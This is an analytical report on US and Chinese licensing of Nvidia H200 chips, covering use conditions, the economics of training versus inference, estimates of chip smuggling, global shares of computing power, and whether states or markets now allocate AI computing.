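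All these conditions come from The Information's two unnamed sources. The South China Morning Post had its own source, but Feng cites that person only for the plan to allow limited purchases. Trivium China said it would not consider the plan final until the chips had been paid for and delivered. Some chips have since arrived, which supports the report of limited purchases but not the reported conditions.

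The public-data condition may be the stricter of the two. A chatbot running on H200s processes whatever users type, including private information, so this condition alone would rule out most consumer inference. It would also rule out some training. ByteDance could train a language model on web pages, but not a video recommender on its Chinese users' viewing histories. A hospital could not rent the chips to train a diagnostic model on patient records.

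### Can officials check?

Nothing is publicly known about inspections, reporting duties or penalties. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) can probably best enforce the conditions by rejecting future chip applications from companies caught breaking them.

Officials could notice a large violation, such as a popular chatbot running entirely on H200s, but smaller ones would be hard to spot because a chip can switch from training to inference within minutes. The two tasks also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The chips run inference to write those answers. A sensible official would count this as training, but a company could also sell some of the same capacity to users and describe all of it as training.

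It is also unclear whether the conditions apply to chips in Hong Kong, although China's limits on cross-border data would keep much customer information off those chips anyway.

The conditions steer H200s toward training, the work that American controls originally tried hardest to slow.

### Why training and inference suit different chips

In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once and uses each weight it reads from memory for thousands of calculations. Arithmetic speed and the links between chips therefore usually matter more than memory bandwidth.

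Inference has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does. It then writes the answer, and memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it can do this. A small model can run on one chip, but a very large one has to be split across several, so the links between chips matter for inference too. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max has 2.4 trillion weights, according to a transcript of the company's November results call. At one byte each, the weights alone would need 18 H200s, without counting the memory used for users' requests.

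| | Nvidia H200 | Huawei 910C | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (TPP) | 15,832 | about 12,000 | about 8,000 | under 4,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 141 | 128 | 144 | 48–96 (estimate) |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 1,300–1,800 (estimate) |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | about 780 | 2,000 | about 130 (estimate) |
| Programming system | CUDA | CANN | CANN | CUDA |

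The 910C's figures come from Huawei's 2025 paper on CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of the chips. The 950DT's figures are specifications that Huawei announced in September 2025 for a chip scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, so they describe a plan rather than tested hardware. The estimates for the RTX Pro 5500 assume that it falls between Nvidia's RTX Pro 5000 and 6000 and that, like them, it uses an ordinary computer connection instead of Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links.

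The RTX card can run small and medium-sized models well, but its slow links make it a poor choice for training a large one.

The comparison with Huawei is more surprising because Beijing's split makes little sense from the specifications alone. The 910C has 76% of the H200's arithmetic speed and 67% of its memory bandwidth, so it should be relatively better at training than at generating answers. Its links aren't far behind the H200's either.

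Software and reliability probably explain the difference. A training run keeps thousands of chips synchronized for weeks, and one failure can stop them all until engineers restart from the last saved copy. If an inference server fails, a few users have to resend their requests. Researchers also keep changing their training code, and each new operation has to work well in Huawei's CANN software. A finished model changes much less, so engineers can optimize it for Huawei chips once and run it for months.

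DeepSeek's experience supports this explanation. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train a model on Huawei chips after officials encouraged it to, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei chips for inference.

### An illustration: 100 H200s and 200 domestic chips

The numbers in this example are invented. A company has 100 H200s and 200 domestic chips. Each H200 can do one unit of training or one unit of inference a day, and each domestic chip can do 0.3 units of training or 0.6 units of inference a day.

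Suppose the company moves one unit of training from an H200 to domestic chips. It needs 3.33 domestic chips (1 ÷ 0.3), which could otherwise have done two units of inference (3.33 × 0.6). The freed H200 can do only one. The company therefore loses one unit of inference for each unit of training it moves, so it will use its H200s for training first, regardless of Beijing's instructions.

| Training needed | Chips on training | Inference without the rule | Inference with the rule |
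|---|---|---|---|
| 130 units | 100 H200s, 100 domestic | 60 | 60 |
| 100 units | 100 H200s | 120 | 120 |
| 60 units | 60 H200s | 160 | 120 |

The rule doesn't hurt the company in the first two rows. In the last row, the company has 40 more H200s than it needs for training and can't use them for inference, so it loses a quarter of its inference capacity. It could use the spare chips for extra training, but it would rather use them to serve users.

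ByteDance is known to have received only about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, but it had planned to rent the equivalent of about 82,000 in Malaysia. Even if much of that rented capacity was for inference, the largest companies probably have more training to do than their H200s can handle, which puts them in the first row. The rule may still reduce their flexibility, because they can't use the chips for inference between training runs or when users are busiest.

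The result depends on domestic chips being worse at training than at inference. If a better domestic chip did 0.7 units of training and still 0.6 of inference, the company would prefer to use its H200s for inference first. With 100 units of training to do, it could supply 134 units of inference without the rule but only 120 with it. Beijing's condition would therefore sacrifice more inference capacity as Chinese chips got better at training, though companies would also need the H200 less.

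### What the companies use

Chinese AI companies have usually trained on foreign chips and run inference on domestic ones. The industry calls this *wai xun nei tui*, roughly "train foreign, infer domestic," according to the Chinese outlet Dingjiao One.

Alibaba is now moving away from that pattern. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on November 19, 2026 that the company was training the next generation of Qwen on chips from its own unit, T-Head, but he did not disclose what share of the training they handle. Model Studio, the service through which customers use Alibaba's models, also runs inference on domestic chips. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Wu expects T-Head's chips to fully support the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, which implies that they don't yet. Alibaba is also preparing to take T-Head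 public, so it has a reason to present the chips favorably.

Alibaba still plans to use its best hardware for training. T-Head's flagship chips will go first to improving Alibaba's own models and to key partners, while Alibaba buys a wider mix of chips, some from other Chinese makers, for inference. The priorities are the same as in the example above, but with a domestic chip instead of the H200.

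The evidence on Tencent is less direct. On a call on November 18, its president, Martin Lau, said the new American rule on rented computing would slow training of the company's Hunyuan models, so the next version would take longer. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the call, reports that inference and cloud revenue were unaffected for now. If the rule hurts training but not inference, Tencent was probably doing much of its advanced training on rented foreign chips and serving its users from hardware in China.

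ByteDance has said little publicly about which chips do which work. Its H200s, its planned Blackwells in Malaysia and its order for RTX cards are consistent with the usual division between training and inference, but companies can use H200s and Blackwells for either. There is no public confirmation that DeepSeek has received any H200s. The Straits Times reported in a headline that DeepSeek was developing its own chip.

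Some companies have trained on Huawei hardware for longer. iFlytek, a speech and language AI company on the U.S. Entity List, built its large models on Huawei chips. Zhipu, an AI developer also on the list, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei chips. Both had more reason than Tencent to put up with the difficulties because the list limited their access to American chips. Their models show that large-scale training on Chinese chips is possible, but not whether it is as fast or cheap as training on an H200.

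Inference may be the larger market. Tencent's office assistant, WorkBuddy, processes more than 100 trillion tokens a day, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that about 1,800 Nvidia H800s had handled 776 billion tokens in a day. At that rate, WorkBuddy alone would need:

100 trillion ÷ 776 billion × 1,814 ≈ 234,000 chips

That is more H200-class chips than Beijing planned to admit in July for all companies combined. The true number could be far lower or higher, because models differ in size and software has improved since 2025. Tencent also runs many other developers' models in WorkBuddy, possibly on those developers' hardware. Still, the estimate suggests Beijing kept a very large market for Chinese chipmakers when it reserved inference for them.

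### Own products or cloud customers first?

When chips are short, a company that both develops AI and rents out computing power has to choose between its own teams and its customers. Tencent used to give priority to its own teams. In November 2025 it told investors that it was doing so, and that its cloud revenue would have grown faster with more AI chips.

Tencent said in its results for the third quarter of 2026 that it had allocated more computing power to renting out chips and selling access to models. It credited this change, along with WorkBuddy, for faster cloud growth. Cloud revenue growth rose to 35%, from 21% in the previous quarter. Revenue from renting out AI chips grew more than 30% from a year earlier, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

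Licensed H200s can't explain much of this. At $27,000 each, the 10,000 that Tencent received would cost about 1.8 billion yuan, roughly 2% of its 81.4 billion yuan in capital spending that quarter. They may have freed a few older chips for customers, but Tencent's other purchases were far larger.

Alibaba's policy is to give its own models and key partners priority over ordinary cloud customers for T-Head's flagship chips, but those customers are not being shut out. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers rose 64% in the third quarter, with demand from carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies as well as AI developers.

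Revenue can rise because customers get more computing power or because they pay more for it, and prices rose in 2026. Alibaba Cloud announced in March that it would charge up to 34% more for some AI computing products, including capacity on T-Head's chips. Zhipu limited sales of its coding subscription in January and raised the price by at least 30% in February. Both companies acted before any sizable H200 deliveries, and neither decision shows that licensed chips were being withheld from customers.

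### Do smaller users get less?

Small companies almost certainly get fewer licensed H200s directly. The reported approvals and deliveries went to large internet companies, and DeepSeek was among the planned buyers. A startup could in principle rent H200s from one of these companies, but both governments discourage that, and it is much simpler for the companies to use the chips in-house. The American rules require disclosures about customers and remote users, and Beijing's public-data condition would make a cloud company responsible for its tenants' data.

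In January, officials named university research as a reason to approve H200 purchases, but there is no public sign that university laboratories gained much from this. Northwestern Polytechnical University made the best-known university purchase, of two cards. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) treats them as restricted chips that got past American controls.

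Outside customers who only want to use finished models, such as customers of Model Studio, can benefit from licensed H200s without using one. In the example above, an H200 that takes over one unit of training frees enough domestic chips for two units of inference, which a cloud company can sell. A small laboratory that wants to train its own model gains less, because the domestic chips it can rent are weakest at training.

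No large Chinese cloud company publishes how it divides its chips among internal teams, large customers and small ones. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether small users' share has fallen or whether all users are short of chips.

### Licensing or the worldwide shortage?

Chip licensing was not the only cause of the shortage. Amazon raised the price of reserved H200 capacity by about 15% in January 2026, although its American data centers need no export license. The Straits Times reported in July that both Chinese and American laboratories were struggling to find enough computing power. Alibaba spent 60% more on capital projects in the third quarter than a year earlier, reportedly citing more expensive chip components as one reason. Wu told investors he expects global demand for computing power to exceed supply for several years.

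Different chips are also scarce for different reasons. Manufacturing limited the supply of H200s in December 2025, but by November 2026 the main obstacle on the mainland was getting Beijing's permission. The main obstacle is American policy for Blackwell chips and factory capacity for the RTX Pro 5500.

These shortages add to one another. A company that can't import H200s may order more RTX cards or rent more chips abroad, both of which were also getting harder to find. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a "51% non-Chinese quota" for Nvidia's cloud partners about a week before Washington published its own rule.

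Ending both governments' limits on the H200 would help Chinese companies less than one would expect from the political argument. The July allowance of up to 200,000 chips has about 22% of the computing power of a data center with 400,000 Blackwells, the size that The Straits Times gives for a very large one. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have about two-thirds as much as that data center. That much computing power would be a large gain for training in China, but companies would still have far more inference to run than these chips could handle.

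Alibaba's forecasts give a rough idea of what the November rule on rented computing may cost. The company had expected its cloud revenue to grow 50% in the fiscal year beginning in April 2027 but now expects 30% to 45%, which would leave that year's revenue 3% to 13% lower than planned. Wu blamed both the new export controls and uncertain supply, so the reduction doesn't measure the effect of licensing alone. He expects growth to return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028, as T-Head's production expands. According to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Lau thinks the American restrictions will slow AI in China but that Chinese chipmakers will catch up.

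## How do the licenses change where AI computing is located?

So far, the licenses have changed very little about where AI computing is located. About 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The licensed H200s that Nvidia has sold would add about 5% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips have probably added several times as much.

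### Location, ownership and use

The 72% and 10% figures come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the supply of AI chips. The estimates combine customs records with figures for China's own chip production. Customs records are useful because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most cross a border on their way to a data center.

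The American share of global AI computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China had about 18% of the AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead, using vendors' sales, company accounts and analysts' estimates. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

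| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where new chips went, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owned the chips, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Where known large clusters were, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The last row, an older count by Epoch AI, is the least reliable. It depends on finding individual data centers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds. China's share could still have been 15% or less, because the data also missed many American clusters.

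One chip can count toward three different countries. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. A count by location would assign them to Malaysia, a count by owner to Aolani, and a count by user to China. Anthropic and OpenAI also mostly use chips they don't own, since they rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. The H200s in Hong Kong may be missing from the ownership count, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out unsold inventory held by Nvidia.

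Smuggling probably explains most of the difference between the 5% and 10% figures for China. The ownership count excludes smuggled chips, but customs data can include some of them, because China may record an import that no other country recorded as an export to China.

Nobody has a good count of computing power by user. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note by the research firm Rhodium Group, comes closest. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including rented chips. It forecasts a ratio of about six to one in 2027, rising to 12 to one if Washington withdrew the H200 licenses and effectively stopped smuggling and unauthorized renting. If the American total stayed the same, licensed H200s, smuggling and unauthorized renting would account for about half of the computing power Chinese companies are forecast to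 have in 2027.

### The licensed chips in proportion

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 therefore counts as 1, and AMD's MI325X as 20,919 ÷ 15,832, or about 1.32. The chips that Washington had licensed for China by May 2026 come to:

579,868 × 1 + 300,000 × 1.32 ≈ 976,000 H100-equivalents

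Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the AI computing power China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. This implies a legal and domestic stock of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling brings China's total to about 1.9 million.

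Google's 5 million were about a quarter of the world total at the time, so the total was about 20 million. China's 1.9 million was about 9.5% of that, close to the share in the customs estimate.

Huawei reportedly aims to produce 600,000 910C chips in 2026, equal to about 455,000 H100-equivalents. That target is a reasonable yardstick for China's yearly output, although a memory shortage may keep Huawei from reaching it, and other Chinese chipmakers add to the national total.

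American additions are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grows as fast in 2026, the world will add about 32 million H100-equivalents. If the United States gets 78% of that, it will add about 25 million.

| Chips for China | H100-equivalents | Compared with China's stock, end of 2025 | Compared with Huawei's 2026 target | Compared with U.S. additions in 2026 |
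|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed by Washington by May | 976,000 | 51% | 215% | 4% |
| Most that Beijing planned to admit in July | 200,000 | 11% | 44% | 0.8% |
| Covered by Nvidia's licensed sales to October 25 | 89,000 | 5% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent | 20,000 | 1% | 4% | 0.1% |

The licenses could have increased China's computing power by half, and the United States would add the same amount in about two weeks. At that rate, the United States adds as much computing power every seven hours as ByteDance and Tencent are known to have received.

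A comparison with individual data centers supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, so Nvidia's licensed sales would fill slightly more than one site of that size. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger, and probably more than all the chips Washington had licensed for China by May.

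These comparisons use peak speeds, so they don't account for the H200's better memory or any trouble engineers have getting full performance from Huawei's chips. Both would make the licensed chips somewhat more valuable to China than they appear in the table.

The chips also become less important as the delay continues. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, if the H200s in Hong Kong stay there for nine months, their computing power will be half as large relative to quarterly global sales.

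Opponents of the sales based their warnings on much larger shipments. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Companies did apply to sell more than three million Nvidia and AMD chips, but Washington approved about a quarter of them, and Nvidia's licensed sales would amount to about 3% of the Council's figure. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, Inquisitr reported.

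China's own factories are unlikely to change its share of AI computing power soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

### How many chips were smuggled?

Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is more than seven times what Nvidia's licensed sales would supply. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more than half of China's AI computing power.

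Epoch AI reached these figures by estimating the same quantity in two ways. It first added up allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains and adjusted the total for false claims and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. It then made a second estimate of about 700,000 from reports on how many sellers were active in China and how much each sold.

Two cases make up about 90% of the computing power in the first list. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The other involves Megaspeed. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 are in China, and Epoch's model allows for the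 possibility that none of them are.

The amount of undetected smuggling is the largest unknown. Epoch assumes that journalists and prosecutors have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range much.

Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates is limited evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure and Epoch used part of its model.

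SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips reaching China despite the restrictions. If that counts all the power the data centers need, about twice what the chips draw, it would be roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents if the chips are Hoppers or 1.7 million if they are Blackwells. Smuggling in 2026, which Epoch's estimate doesn't cover, may explain part of the difference from Epoch's median.

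Most of the SemiAnalysis data are private, but some of the evidence is in public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This gap does not prove wrongdoing, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Many of these servers are also ordinary ones that need no license.

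The price per server is stronger evidence. Servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers cost that much. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. These figures don't identify any particular illegal shipment, but together with the criminal cases they make large-scale smuggling very hard to doubt.

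### Rationing computing power by country

The Biden administration tried to deal with both smuggling and foreign data centers in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Malaysia, Brazil and the Gulf states, would get an allowance for each country of 790 million TPP through 2027:

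790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H200s

Small orders didn't count toward the allowance, and companies that met strict security conditions could apply to exceed it. Large cloud companies from the allied group could get a general authorization that required them to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power within the group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. With a million H200s, a company such as Microsoft could have put no more than 70,000 of them in Malaysia.

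The argument for the rule was that chips sent to a friendly country could still end up serving China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded that month, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich described a Chinese company operating a data center across the street from a large Nvidia cluster. ByteDance later planned computing capacity in Malaysia equal to about 82,000 H200s, which alone would have exceeded the country's ordinary three-year allowance. But a country cap would not have stopped Tencent from renting Blackwells in Osaka, because Japan was in the allied group.

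Critics objected that the rule treated friendly countries with suspicion, and the chip industry objected to losing sales. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took 18 months.

The rule of November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including a control on AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. It also restored the license requirements for countries on three older lists, which cover national security, missile technology and arms embargoes.

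| Destination | Diffusion Rule (not enforced) | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Almost unlimited | No general license requirement |
| Poland, Switzerland | National allowance | No general license requirement |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | National allowance | License, except for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | National allowance | License |

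In all of these countries, a data center that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies also needs a license.

### The Gulf, Southeast Asia and Brazil

The Gulf states have negotiated for chips directly with Washington. They have needed licenses since 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. During Trump's visit in May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. That November, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each.

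Each GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so the two authorizations total about 175,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice what Nvidia's licensed sales to China would provide. The larger Emirati plan would exceed a million a year. Washington has therefore been willing to send these two countries newer chips than it allows China, in quantities that could soon be larger. However, authorizations and plans may not lead to deliveries, as the H200 has shown.

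American ownership of a data center matters less for licensing in the Gulf than in Southeast Asia. Microsoft needs a license to ship advanced chips to its own data center in Abu Dhabi, but not to one it owns in Malaysia.

The November rule changed business in Southeast Asia almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues relay a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. They also relay reports that Dell and Supermicro can't deliver servers that customers there have already ordered, that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. If the stoppage lasts, some of this hardware will probably go to the United States or to countries where buyers don't need a license. Chinese companies would lose access to it, and so would Malaysian banks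 and universities that had hoped to rent computing power locally.

In 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia tried to enforce American controls by requiring permits to send U.S. AI chips out of the country. Officials stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers in October 2026, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025.

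Washington is asking Malaysia to police buyers of advanced Nvidia chips, but Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament that Malaysia didn't have the records it needed to do more. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the government has asked Washington which companies import the chips. BIS will learn more of these names as companies apply for licenses, but it may not be free to share them because American law generally keeps licensing information secret.

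Singapore and Thailand have also had high-profile cases. On November 23, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List, Rhodium Group reported. In May, American authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI program over the alleged diversion of billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*. Indonesia's best-known case was Indosat's deal to rent computing power to the Shanghai company INF Tech.

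Brazil is harder to explain because there is much less public evidence of diversion there. In 2025, TikTok announced plans for a large data center in the state of Ceará, which may have drawn U.S. officials' attention, but BIS cites only the general risk of diversion.

### What does the gap between models show?

American AI models are better than Chinese ones by less than the difference in computing power might suggest. On Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, the top American model scored 1,503 in 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Under the formula behind such scores, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

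1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

The score doesn't establish whether the chip controls failed, because it doesn't show what Chinese developers would have built with more chips. Critics can take it as proof of failure, since Chinese developers nearly caught up anyway. Supporters can answer that the Chinese models would have been ahead without the controls.

The gap also doesn't show how many chips Chinese developers had. The controls were supposed to deprive them of computing power, but the developers still used older Nvidia chips, rented Blackwells and smuggled hardware. A small gap may therefore mean that developers got around the controls, which is an argument for enforcing them, or that computing power matters less than the controls' supporters think, which is an argument for dropping them.

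Developers can make up for some missing chips by finding more efficient training methods, copying ideas that competitors have published, or training a model on answers from a stronger one. This last technique, called distillation, lets a Chinese developer benefit from computing power that an American company paid for. A company can also concentrate its scarce chips on one excellent model and have too few left to serve many users or run many experiments, a shortage that wouldn't show up in Arena.

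The gap in revenue is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A lack of chips to serve customers could be part of the reason, but so could lower prices in China and foreign buyers' distrust of Chinese suppliers.

The Arena scores provide almost no evidence about the H200 licenses, because Stanford published its report in the spring of 2026 and the first sizable H200 deliveries came in August. Even if training began the day those chips arrived, the resulting model would probably take months to appear.

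Tencent may provide a better test. Its president has said that the new limits on rented chips will delay the next Hunyuan model, and the company's existing data center suppliers have until February 17 to get licenses. If the delay ends when Tencent finds other chips, a shortage of computing power was probably the cause. If it continues even then, the company may have been blaming the U.S. limits for its own problems.

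## Do the two regimes move decisions about computing from markets to states?

The two regimes move only some decisions about computing from markets to states. The two governments now decide which Chinese companies may buy H200s, and their limits determine how many arrive. They have much less control over how a company uses its chips, and Nvidia still sets the official price. Most of China's computing power comes from sources that don't need both governments' approval.

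Market power is a company's ability to set prices above the competitive level or to keep rivals out. State discretion is officials' freedom to choose an outcome that no published rule requires. Both can increase at once. When Chinese officials let ByteDance import 10,000 chips and a startup none, they exercise discretion, and ByteDance gains an advantage over a possible rival.

### Five decisions

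| Decision | Before August 2022 | Licensed H200s in December 2026 | Shift toward states |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips | Buyers' budgets and Nvidia's supply | The tighter of two government limits | Large |
| Which buyers | Nvidia and its distributors, with some companies barred | Both governments, buyer by buyer | Very large |
| What use | The owner, except for military and weapons work | The owner, under conditions that are hard to check | Small in practice |
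| What location | The owner, within China's planning and power limits | Both governments | Large |
| What price | Nvidia and resellers | Nvidia and resellers, with a U.S. duty added | Small |

In 2021, Alibaba could order Nvidia's best chips without asking either government. How many it got depended on its budget and on how Nvidia divided a limited supply among its customers. According to Jensen Huang, Nvidia had almost all of China's market for AI data center chips, so the market consisted mostly of one seller and a few large customers.

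Both states also influenced decisions about computing. In 2015, U.S. officials refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. In 2019, Washington began cutting Huawei off from U.S. technology. In February 2022, Beijing launched a national plan to move data center work to western provinces with cheaper power.

The choice of buyers has shifted most from markets to states. BIS gave several companies identical allotments of 75,000 chips, and the NDRC reportedly reviews orders one at a time, so a company can't get more H200s simply by offering more money. The seller files the American license application, so Nvidia can still exclude a Chinese company by not applying to supply it.

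The two governments have little practical control over how chips are used. Both attach conditions on use, but an owner can switch a chip from training to inference in minutes. Location is easier to control, because a server has to cross a border. Even so, the two regimes mainly affect where Chinese companies' chips can go. The five American companies that own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power can build at home without a license, and they choose sites mainly for electricity, land and network connections.

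Nvidia and resellers, not officials, decide what to charge for the H200, but the two governments affect what users on the mainland pay by making the chip scarce.

### The argument, premise by premise

Someone who thinks that states have taken over from markets could argue as follows:

1. Before the controls, companies decided how much computing power Chinese developers got.
2. Each government can now stop a sale at its own discretion.
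3. A company that either government refuses can't get comparable computing power elsewhere.
4. The results are the ones that officials chose.
5. So officials now make the decisions that companies used to make.

Companies did mostly decide who got computing power in the past, though not in a competitive market. The evidence that governments now use discretion is stronger still. Washington restricted the H20 and agreed to license it again within months, although the chip had not changed. Beijing went from nearly banning the H200 to clearing 400,000 of them within a month. Published U.S. ceilings limit which chips officials will consider, but no published rule determines how many each buyer gets.

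A refused company still has other sources of computing power. Three of them would each provide more than Nvidia's licensed H200 sales: the reported rental deals, the RTX cards that one large buyer expects to reach China by the end of 2027, and the chips already smuggled in.

Computing power from smugglers or on RTX cards costs more, so for a large company the controls work more like a steep, uneven tax than a ration. They may come closer to a ration in 2027, because Washington has begun to close the alternatives one by one.

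Companies also influence the limits governments set. BIS probably set its performance ceiling to fit AMD's MI325X. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the annual defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The act would have required chip companies to serve American buyers before exporting. A month later, BIS included a softer version of this requirement in its H200 rule, under which sellers certify that exports won't delay American orders.

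Lobbying is ambiguous evidence, though, because a company that spends millions of dollars trying to influence a decision doesn't make that decision itself. In 2021, Nvidia didn't need to lobby anyone to sell its best chips in Shenzhen, because no official could stop the sale. Officials' power would be a formality if Nvidia always got its way, but its record is mixed. It won the H200 decision and defeated the GAIN AI Act, while Blackwell stayed banned and Beijing kept most of the H200s out.

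Some of the power that Nvidia lost went to other companies. Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon don't have to compete with freely available H200s. ByteDance gets chips at the official price, while smaller developers have to buy from resellers. American cloud companies in Southeast Asia don't need the license that their local competitors need. In each case, government discretion has created or strengthened private market power.

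### Do idle chips show control?

The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong look like strong evidence for the remaining premise, that officials chose the results, because Nvidia and its customers would be unlikely to choose to leave about $16 billion of hardware unused.

But a government can block an outcome without choosing what happens instead. If U.S. officials wanted China to go without the chips, they could have refused the licenses. If they wanted China to use the chips and become more dependent on Nvidia, the unused stockpile is a failure. Beijing reportedly told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so the stockpile's location fits its instructions. It is harder to explain by Beijing's wishes why the chips sit idle, because companies were apparently free to run them in Hong Kong. If Chinese officials had wanted nobody to use the chips, they could have repeated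 January's order not to buy them.

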